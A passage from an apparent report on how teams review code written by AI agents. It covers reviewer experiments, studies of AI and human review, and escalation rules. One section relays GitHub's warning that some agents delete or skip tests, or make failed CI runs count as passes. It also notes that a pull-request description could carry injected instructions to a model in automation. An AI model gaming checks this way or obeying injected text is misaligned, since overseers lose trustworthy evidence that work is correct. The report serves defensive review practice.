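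The third experiment used a panel of four AI reviewers. The table gives the number of runs, out of five, in which each reviewer found the fault.

| Planted fault | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Uses the wrong boundary for the gas industry's trading day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Accepts the external cause of an injury as the main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
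| Applies a ship number's check-digit weights in the wrong order | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Miscalculates an electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Amazon Q ran on a Claude model, so the panel covers three model families.

Textbook mistakes, such as a loop that stops one item early, leave signs in the code. But a function that breaks a trade's convention can be tidy and consistent, so a reviewer can catch the fault only by already knowing the rule. In the fuel example, Claude stated the swapped reserves as the official rule in all five runs. The four reviewers would have approved that function three to one in a vote, so a team with several AI reviewers should investigate every serious finding, even if only one reviewer reports it.

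A company's private rules are even harder for AI reviewers to check, because no model's training data includes them. If the shop doesn't refund delivery charges but hasn't documented that rule, every model on the panel would probably approve a function that refunds them.

The three experiments cover only 15 faults, and five reviews of the same function are closer to one observation repeated than to five separate ones. Even if the reviews were independent, five misses out of five would be compatible with a true detection rate of up to 45% at the 95% confidence level. The results can also depend on small clues in the code. When Zietsman removed an unused line that hinted at the gas-day fault, Amazon Q's score fell from five to two.

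The scenarios caught all 15 faults, but Zietsman had aimed each one at a known fault. A team writing scenarios in advance would miss some faults. The experiments also compared AI review to scenarios, not AI reviewers with a specification to AI reviewers without one. The nearest thing to that second comparison happened by accident, when comments in the second set of functions turned out to state the rules. Claude was checking the code against the comments, so Zietsman replaced them with neutral descriptions and reran the reviews.

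AI reviewers are unreliable even when given a written requirement, and here too different models make similar errors. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that five models rejected correct code for mostly the same four reasons: they reported a nonexistent logic error, added an unstated requirement, claimed a mistake at a boundary value, or misread the specification.

### Tests from the same source

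The agent's own tests can share its mistakes in the same way, as they did when the agent applied the shop's refund limit to each request instead of the whole order. A second copy of the model might then review the function and the tests and find them consistent. The team would have code that runs, passing tests and a clean review, all based on the same misreading of the rule.

Zietsman cites a 2025 paper by Ma and colleagues, *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, in which the errors of model-written tests clustered tightly while people's errors varied widely. The tests repeated the error patterns of the model that wrote them. Adding more tests from the same model may therefore raise coverage without catching many more of the faults that matter.

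### How often a product reviews its own code

*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.83 million agent-written changes in public records from January 2024 to April 2026 and found an AI review on 248,641 of them (8.8%). The number with an AI review rose from about 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to roughly 80,000 in the third. The same product wrote and reviewed the change in about 84% of these cases, but the share depends heavily on the product.

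| Product that wrote the change | Changes with an AI review | Share reviewed by the same product |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 173,957 | 95.7% |
| OpenAI Codex | 68,848 | 54.1% |
| Devin | 4,982 | 76.5% |
| Cursor | 2,309 | 0% |
| Claude Code | 2,052 | 0.5% |
| Amazon Q | 583 | 91.8% |

One product may offer several models, and two products may run on the same one, so a Copilot review of a Codex change could be less independent than a Copilot review of a Copilot change. Public records rarely identify the model and don't list the faults that were actually in the code, so Selvanayagam and Ghaleb can't tell whether products miss more faults in their own code.

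Three of the four products that both write and review code left 58–65% more comments, on average, on their own changes than on other products' changes. That doesn't suggest that they approve their own work without scrutiny. But a small number of heavily commented changes caused most of the difference, and those changes may have drawn more comments because they were larger.

### What people and AI reviewers comment on

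Reviewers can also differ in what they look for. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compares people and AI reviewers across 278,790 conversations in 300 open-source projects from 2022 to November 2025. Each conversation is a thread of comments on particular lines of code. A language model sorted the comments by type, and one of the researchers checked a sample.

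Over 95% of the AI reviewers' comments suggested improvements to the code or pointed out defects. People made many such comments too, but 31% of their comments on human-written code, and 17% on agent-written code, were questions about purpose or context. One person asked why a change removed a stand-in login credential from a test. People also shared project knowledge, such as which existing file to copy. Such comments can reveal a rule that isn't in the code, and Zietsman's AI reviewers failed on rules of that kind.

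Most AI reviews in this study were of human-written code. Only 928 conversations, or 0.3%, began with an AI reviewer commenting on an agent's change, and in 94% of those, the agent was reviewing its own code.

Authors adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from AI reviewers. But the AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions and people made 25,673, so authors adopted roughly 14,500 from each group. Somebody also had to read or ignore the about 73,000 AI suggestions that authors didn't adopt.

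Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted if a later edit left the same line closer to the suggestion than to the original code, and that edit was still there when the change merged. This measures what the code's author did, which may not reflect whether the suggestion was right. The author may accept a wrong suggestion that sounds convincing, turn down a correct one, or find a better fix for the problem it identified.

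Developers often reject AI suggestions for reasons other than error. The researchers examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had drawn a reply and found that 28.7% were incorrect. In another 24.0% of cases the author fixed the problem another way, in 16.4% no change was needed, and in 10.2% the developer preferred a different style. If the same shares held for every unadopted suggestion, about 24% of all AI suggestions would be wrong, although authors did not adopt 83%. Human reviewers may also have had an advantage unrelated to accuracy, because many of them can withhold approval until the author complies. The most important limitation is that adoption rates leave out the faults that no reviewer mentioned, which are the ones that matter for independence.

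People exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments when reviewing agent-written code than when reviewing human-written code, which averaged 1.76 rounds. That is about one extra round in every five conversations. Some of the discussion was wasted effort. In one 16-turn exchange, an agent offered to open a separate pull request and then said it couldn't. Longer conversations therefore don't show that people were checking agents' code more closely.

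### When a person starts from an AI review

If a person and an AI reviewer miss different faults, they could catch more together than either would alone. Two experiments from 2024, which used much weaker models than today's, showed that the full benefit of pairing them is hard to get.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code that ChatGPT had written. OpenAI asked contractors to add subtle bugs to the code, choosing ones that an AI critic missed at least once in three tries. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then spent about 50 minutes reviewing each example, but the AI critic still caught substantially more of the planted bugs.

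Contractors who started from the critic's comments caught about as many bugs as the critic alone but reported fewer nonexistent ones. They often deleted the critic's comments and seldom added their own, so they mainly filtered out false alarms and found few bugs the critic had missed. OpenAI had an interest in the result, and the contractors reviewed isolated answers rather than a product they knew.

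In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews of small programs with planted problems. Depending on the review, a developer worked alone, started from a ChatGPT review, or started from a list of every planted problem, which the researchers presented as automatically generated.

In one experiment, developers who started from ChatGPT's code review kept 89% of the issues it raised. They concentrated on the lines it had commented on, while developers working alone looked in more varied places. Starting from ChatGPT's review helped them report more minor problems but no more serious ones. It saved no time, even when they were given the complete list of issues, because they still had to check each comment against the code. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) cites the experiment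 as evidence that starting from an AI review is counterproductive. This slightly overstates the result, since developers found no fewer serious problems with AI help, but they lost much of their independence from the AI reviewer.

People and AI now commonly review the same agent-written changes. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, people and AI both reviewed 34% of the agent-written changes with recorded reviews, while people alone reviewed only 8%. An AI therefore also reviewed about four in five of the changes that a person reviewed. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that AI reviews typically begin within minutes, so the AI comments are probably already there when the person opens the change.

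Newer studies describe how people and AI reviewers interact, but they don't repeat Tufano's comparison using current agents. In Zhong's data, at least 85% of conversations started by an AI reviewer ended after its first comment, so people rarely questioned its findings or built on them.

Kwon (2026), in *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, gives a small example of complementary findings. A quality-assurance engineer read five files from AI agent projects and listed eight problems before any AI review. Three were defects in a document of instructions, including text that broke off midway and placeholders that would stop the sample code from running. Claude missed all three in every run. The list contains only problems the engineer found, so it can't show how many problems Claude would have caught that the engineer missed.

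The obvious remedy, already suggested for overreliance, is for the person to review the code before reading the AI reviewer's comments. For critical code, a team could hide those comments until the human reviewer has submitted an opinion. For ordinary changes, the person may have only a few minutes, which may be better spent filtering the AI reviewer's findings.

### Whether different models and fresh context help

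Many teams try to make AI review more independent by using a model from another company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests this has some benefit, because models from the same developer or with the same architecture made more similar errors. But on one set of mostly multiple-choice tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random guesses among three wrong answers. More accurate models also made more similar errors, so the benefit of using another company's model may shrink as models improve.

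Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether a second AI review finds more errors when a different model does it. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work in Korean (ten Python modules, ten tutorials and ten scripts for talks), each with five planted errors. Claude and three models from other companies then reviewed them. A first Claude review found 56 of the 150 errors. A second Claude review found eight more, for a total of 64 (42.7%). When GPT-5.4 did the second review instead, it found 29 more, for a total of 85 (56.7%).

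Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 82 of 145 errors. They would have found about 96 if their misses had been unrelated. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.3 between their misses, so using a different model gave partial independence. Some of the gain may also have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of the same 145 errors, and the difference between 76 and 82 could easily be chance.

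The result may not carry over to code. On the ten code modules, Claude scored higher than GPT-5.4 on a combined measure of precision and recall, and GPT-5.4's advantage came from the tutorials and scripts. Song worked alone and used an unaudited program to determine which errors each review had found. The original outputs of the Claude reviews no longer exist, so they can't be checked.

Fresh context means starting the review in a new session, without the conversation in which the agent wrote the code, so the reviewer can't rely on the agent's earlier reasoning. The evidence that this helps is weaker. In Song's data, Claude scored 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original one. The difference was not significant, and Claude found largely the same errors in both. A second review within the original session scored only 21.7%, significantly lower than the review in a new session. Starting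 a new session takes little effort, so teams may as well do it, but they shouldn't count the result as an independent check.

Longer instructions don't seem to help much either. Kwon compared a detailed review protocol with a one-sentence prompt in 184 runs, using two Claude models and 16 known defects. Under strict scoring, the detection rate was 6.3 percentage points lower with the protocol, which could be chance, and 16.7 points higher with the stronger model than with the weaker one. The protocol had led by 25% to 0% in an earlier run, but when Kwon repeated that run with blind scoring, the lead shrank to six hits against five, out of 24 each.

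### Hidden tests and deterministic tools

Another approach is to change the evidence instead of the model. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites a test of 2,880 scenarios in which models voting on the same evidence approved 62.9% of risky proposals, while checks that drew on independent sources approved 22.9%. Both figures are second-hand, and the proposals may have had little in common with code changes, but the results fit Zietsman's argument that several models can all lack the same fact.

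Hidden tests supply new evidence if they are based on the request rather than the code. They also stop an agent from adjusting its code until those tests pass. In the SpecBench results described earlier, agents did worse on tests they couldn't see, which supports hiding some. But if the model that wrote the code also writes the hidden tests, it may repeat its misreading of the request. At the shop, the finance manager could list five refunds and the right result for each before the agent starts. An engineer could turn them into tests in a few minutes and keep them where the agent can't access them.

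Deterministic tools, such as compilers, static analysers and proof tools, don't depend on a language model's judgement, so a persuasive description of a change can't affect them. The problems they miss should therefore be largely unrelated to those an AI reviewer misses, though they can miss many. Kwon ran the analyser Semgrep on four of the code files, and it reported nothing. A second tool, Ruff, flagged the code behind one of the five problems the engineer had listed in those files, but didn't identify why it was harmful.

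Standard rules don't cover a project's own requirements, but the shop can add a rule that rejects any customer page that fetches an order without checking who owns the order. That rule would catch the fault in the combined order function whichever model wrote or reviewed the code, but it wouldn't cover refunds.

A team can measure how much its checks overlap by running them on the faults behind its past production incidents. If the existing AI reviewer misses 20 of 60 faults, a second reviewer's value depends on how many of those 20 it catches. One that catches 40 of the 60 but only three of those 20 adds less than a narrow rule that catches six faults, all of them among the 20 that the existing reviewer missed.

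## What to do when a reviewer cannot understand a change

Under any of the four proposals, a change can pass its tests, an AI review and a static analyser and still leave the reviewer unsure what it does. Developers in the Singh experiment accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex, which suggests that confusion doesn't reliably make people cautious. A team therefore needs a rule for when a reviewer should stop and what to do next.

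### Three questions before approval

People tend to overrate how well they understand things, so a reviewer's feeling that she understands a change is weak evidence. A team can instead ask her to write down the answers to three questions before she approves it:

- What is the change for, in one sentence?
- What would break if part of it failed?
- Who will maintain the code after the merge?

If she can't answer one of them, she isn't ready to approve the change.

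The team can test a reviewer's answer about what would break. Suppose an agent adds parcel tracking from a new courier to an online shop's order page. The reviewer predicts that if the courier's service goes down, the page will show that tracking is unavailable and still display the rest of the order. She can check this by cutting the connection in a test copy of the shop. If the whole page fails, she has misunderstood something, even if the code seemed clear.

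A reviewer may know what a change is for and still be unable to predict how it could fail. Most respondents to the LeadDev survey said they grasp the intent of AI-written code but not every detail, so they might have this problem. A reviewer may also fully understand a change that nobody has agreed to maintain. Whoever has to repair that code a year later will then have to learn it from scratch.

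### What reviewers say they would do

For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman and colleagues asked their 239 practitioners matched questions about human-written and AI-written changes.

| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| My own reasoning through the critical cases is sufficient evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| I would block approval while uncertainty remains | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Unclear ownership is a reason to pause the review | 14.6% | 29.3% |

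Respondents also relied less on test coverage when an AI had written the code. They gave higher priority to inspecting the tests and running the code themselves, and more of them would rewrite part of it as a check. 61.1% said they require more evidence for AI-written changes.

These are all stated intentions, from respondents who had no colleague waiting for an answer and no queue of other changes. Reviewers at He's firm had both, and they mostly approved the extra changes without comment. Asking about human and AI authors side by side may also have encouraged respondents to report a difference. Even by their own account, more than half would not block an AI-written change they were still unsure about.

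### Signs that a change should go back

Reviewers can spot some problems before they try to understand the code. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* gives four signs that a reviewer should ask for a smaller pull request:

- The change touches more than five unrelated files.
- The reviewer can't describe its purpose in one sentence.
- The agent has no implementation plan, or the description is empty.
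- CI is failing and the change edits only test files.

The guide dates from 7 May 2026, according to @IT's *AIが書いたコード「問題なさそう」こそ本当は危ない GitHubが警告する“地雷”の正体* (2026), a Japanese news article. The guide gives practical advice but does not test whether it works. GitHub sells Copilot and recommends running a Copilot review before a person starts reviewing.

An agent that edits only the tests while CI is failing may be changing the tests to fit its code. GitHub warns that some agents delete tests, skip automatic code checks or add a command that makes a failed test run count as a success. It advises blocking any change that weakens CI until someone justifies the weakening. Before reading the product code, reviewers should check whether the agent has lowered the required test coverage, removed, renamed or skipped any tests, stopped CI from running on some pull requests, or added conditions to a CI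 step. This check should come first because passing a weakened CI is weaker evidence that the code works. Some of these changes can be justified. For example, if a shop stops selling gift cards, the agent should delete the gift card tests.

GitHub also asks reviewers to search for an existing equivalent whenever an agent adds a helper function, and to insist that the author consolidate duplicates before the merge. Otherwise later agents will copy the duplicate. But the shop lost its ownership check when an agent combined two functions that looked alike, so the reviewer should find out why there are two versions before asking the author to consolidate them.

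Some changes build a language model into the team's automation. GitHub would block such a change if it inserts text from strangers into the model's instructions without cleaning it, or runs the model's output as commands without checking it. Otherwise, an attacker could write a pull request description that tells the model to do something harmful.

GitHub's routine of checks takes ten minutes. The reviewer spends about three of them tracing the most important piece of logic from input to output, which GitHub says a reviewer can't skip. Even at ten minutes each, the shop's 40 daily changes would take 400 minutes, and its reviewers have only 360, so it would still need to sort changes first.

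### What the reviewer can do next

If a reviewer can't answer the three questions, she has several options, and it usually makes sense to start with the ones that take the least effort.

The reviewer should ask the person who requested the change to explain it, and that person may have to ask the agent. A useful answer points to a line of code or a test that the reviewer can check. If the person can only forward the agent's reply, perhaps nobody understands the change yet. One or two rounds of questions are enough, because GitHub describes agents that misunderstand a comment and keep replying without making progress.

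**A reviewer can ask for the change to be split.** GitHub suggests doing this before writing detailed comments on a large change with no plan, because the reviewer may otherwise waste an hour. If she still can't follow one of the pieces, she has less code to work out.

A reviewer who cannot understand a change can run it. GitHub recommends in its documentation that reviewers of AI-generated code start with functional checks. Running the code also lets the reviewer test her prediction about what would break, but she learns only about the cases she tries.

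A reviewer who cannot understand a change can write her own version of the hardest part from the original request, then compare the two. If they give different results for the same input, she can ask a precise question about the difference. If they agree, she understands at least one version that works. This is slow, so it suits 20 difficult lines better than 2,000.

**Sometimes a reviewer needs to ask the code's owner for information that isn't in the change.** In *Position*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) would require a fuller review when a change affects an interface that other programs use independently, affects ownership, authority or policy, involves a migration or a period in which old and new versions must work together, or needs evidence that depends on something outside the change. In these cases the reviewer should go straight to the owner, because studying the code for longer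 won't reveal the team's past decisions.

**Holding the change** makes sense when somebody is going to supply the missing information. The hold needs a named person responsible and a deadline, or the change will sit in the queue until someone loses patience and merges it. The hold must also block the merge. Jarmak points out that an advisory review can record a rejection without stopping the change. A team can test this by rejecting a harmless change and then trying to merge it.

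The reviewer should reject a change if nobody will maintain it, if its author still can't explain it, or if understanding it would take longer than redoing it. Rejection is less painful than it used to be, because an agent can produce another version in minutes and no colleague has lost a week's work.

These steps take a lot of time. If two changes a day each take 90 minutes to resolve, they use half of the shop's review time and leave time for only nine others at the normal pace. This is a good reason to have the person who submits a change do as much of the explaining and splitting as possible.

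### The courier change, worked to a decision

This example adapts a hypothetical case from Wang and colleagues to the courier change. The shop's programs used to share a master key that opens every customer record. The team is now replacing it with limited keys that each open only the records one job needs. Three old programs may keep using the master key until the end of the month.

The agent works from an outdated copy of the code, finds the master key there and uses it for the courier connection. All the tests pass because they replace the real key check with a stand-in that accepts any key.

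The reviewer receives a 600-line change. She can explain its purpose, but she doesn't know what the key gives access to, so she can't predict what would happen if someone misused the connection. The description doesn't list a maintainer.

The reviewer asks the engineer who requested the change. He passes on the agent's reply that the connection follows the same pattern as the existing ones. That was true of the outdated copy, but the reply doesn't explain what the key gives access to.

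She then asks the agent to split the change. It separates the 450 lines for the order page from the 150 lines that contact the courier. She understands the order page code and approves it, with the tracking panel switched off for now.

Next she runs the remaining code in a test copy of the shop that uses the real key check. Tracking works. She expects the connection's request for a payment record to fail, but it succeeds. She changes the ten lines that choose the key to use one limited to order numbers and tracking codes, and tracking still works. The courier connection apparently doesn't need the master key, but she doesn't know whether the shop allows it.

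The security engineer does know, and she explains the plan for replacing the master key, which no new program may use. She could still grant a temporary exception, which might be sensible if a limited key took weeks to set up, but the reviewer has just made a limited key work in ten lines. The security engineer therefore rejects the 150 lines and asks for a new version, based on the current code, that uses a limited key and includes a test showing that the connection can't open a payment record. The engineer in charge of deliveries agrees to maintain it. When the new version arrives, the reviewer can answer all three questions and approves it.

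If she had known that the key was a permissions issue, she could have gone to the security engineer first and saved perhaps two hours. A program could search each change for new uses of the master key and flag them as permissions issues.

### Accepting code that nobody fully understands

Some practitioners would not always go to this much trouble. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports a 90-minute discussion among 22 participants at a software conference in Germany in July 2026. The group strongly agreed that how far to trust an AI's proposal depends on how critical the decision is, which they saw as a combination of uncertainty and how hard it would be to change course later. One participant would accept "things that I don't fully understand" if they could estimate that the possible damage was limited. Another grew more frightened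 the closer the code came to a live system with millions of users.

This contradicts the view that a person must understand every change before it merges. The only evidence for it is the opinion of a small group. Of the 18 participants who completed a questionnaire, 12 held academic posts and six rated themselves as novices with AI tools.

The participant's condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because the person estimating the damage is the one who doesn't understand the code. The estimate is trustworthy only if it rests on limits outside the change. A team could require four of them:

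- Something other than the new code restricts which data it can read or alter.
- Reverting the change also undoes its effects.
- Somebody would notice a failure soon.
- Nothing important will depend on the code in the meantime.

Code that can't alter any data can still cause harm. Suppose a program reads only a copy of a shop's sales data and produces a weekly report for three managers. If it counts returned goods as sales, the managers may order too much stock for months before anyone notices. The shop can guard against this by comparing the report's total with the accounts each week, and can then accept the program without anyone having followed every line.

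Teams often try to limit damage by releasing a change to a few users first. If the shop takes 2,000 orders a day and gives new code to 1% of customers, a fault that doubles the delivery charge will affect about 20 orders a day, which the shop can refund. But if the new code is the order function without an ownership check, a single customer in that 1% could read the address on anybody's order, so the limited release doesn't protect the other 99%.

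Each time a team accepts a change that its reviewer doesn't understand, it adds to its comprehension debt, even if the change is safe on its own. The focus group worried about a similar problem, which it called cognitive debt. The team could mark such code and require someone to understand it before anything critical depends on it.

### Did Amazon require senior approval?

A simpler escalation rule is to have a senior engineer approve AI-assisted changes. News reports in March 2026 claimed that Amazon had begun requiring this for some AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denies it.

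Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that stopped shoppers from checking out. Rogelberg (2026) recounts that the Financial Times cited internal briefs and emails about a meeting to examine the outages. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, adds that an early draft of a document for the meeting named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but that someone removed the reference before the meeting. According to CNBC, senior vice president Dave Treadwell wrote that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most critical parts of the retail site.

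Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Amazon may have introduced a new review rule that didn't single out AI. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems that required engineers to get two reviews and document their changes before deployment. If the rule applied to all code, it would be consistent with Amazon's denial. Outsiders can't tell what Amazon told its engineers. The reports also don't compare incidents before and after the reset, so the case is no evidence that extra approval works.

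Seniority alone wouldn't have solved the shop's problem either. The security engineer could decide about the courier connection because she knew the plan for the keys. A more senior engineer who didn't know the plan would have had the authority to approve the change but no better grounds to approve it. The wiki incident also shows why a reviewer should check an explanation against the current system. The agent's reply about the courier connection was out of date in much the same way.

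### Making changes easier to understand

Reviewers would need to escalate less often if changes were easier to follow. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) worked on this problem with JetBrains, which sells programming tools and helped fund the research. In a workshop, 17 practitioners listed their difficulties in reviewing AI-written changes to several files. They cast 12 of their 17 "dangerous" votes for trust problems. Seven of them later returned to sketch better tools.

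In the resulting workflow, the reviewer looks first at an overview of the whole change, then at individual files, and finally at short pieces of code. The design includes risk ratings for files and lines, a walk-through of the change, and a way to zoom in and out. For the courier change, such a tool might have sent the reviewer to the ten lines about the key first.

Heander and colleagues showed an animated demonstration to developers in an online survey. They discarded 54 of the 97 responses as AI-generated. The remaining 43 respondents gave the three levels average scores between 3.50 and 3.91 on a five-point scale. Compared with their current tools, 63% expected to spend less effort on review, and 52% expected to spend less on judging how far to trust the code. The respondents had only watched the prototype, not used it, and 35% of them had taken part in the earlier workshops.

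Risk ratings can also direct reviewers to the wrong code, as Meta's highlighted blocks often did. Heander and colleagues designed mainly for developers reviewing changes they asked an agent to make. A colleague seeing the change for the first time lacks that background and may need a different kind of help.

Wang and colleagues propose supplying the background through a shared, versioned record of a project's decisions, which they call a governable consensus layer. It links each decision to the request behind it, the code that implements it and the evidence for it. At the shop, the record would contain the rule about the master key and its three exceptions, so the reviewer could see that the agent's change broke the rule without having to know whom to ask. The record also ties each test result to a version of the code, so a pass on an old version can't count as evidence for a new connection.

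Ten people tried a working version on projects from their jobs and reported that they understood agents' changes faster and more clearly. The same ten then reviewed changes presented in three formats, giving 60 responses. Their decisions scored close to the maximum, so the comparison could show little difference between the formats. A more informative test would use changes that reviewers often get wrong. The record also takes work to maintain, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the links between record and code can make a false claim look consistent.

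The surveys and the focus group record opinions, and the ten-person comparison tested ways of presenting a change, so none of them shows whether an escalation rule prevents faults. A company could test such a rule by running the planted-fault exercise described earlier on difficult changes, with one group of reviewers answering the three questions and following the steps while another reviews as usual. The company should record how much time each group spends. If the first group catches more faults but reviews only half as many changes, the rule may be worth keeping for login and payments but not for the weekly sales report.
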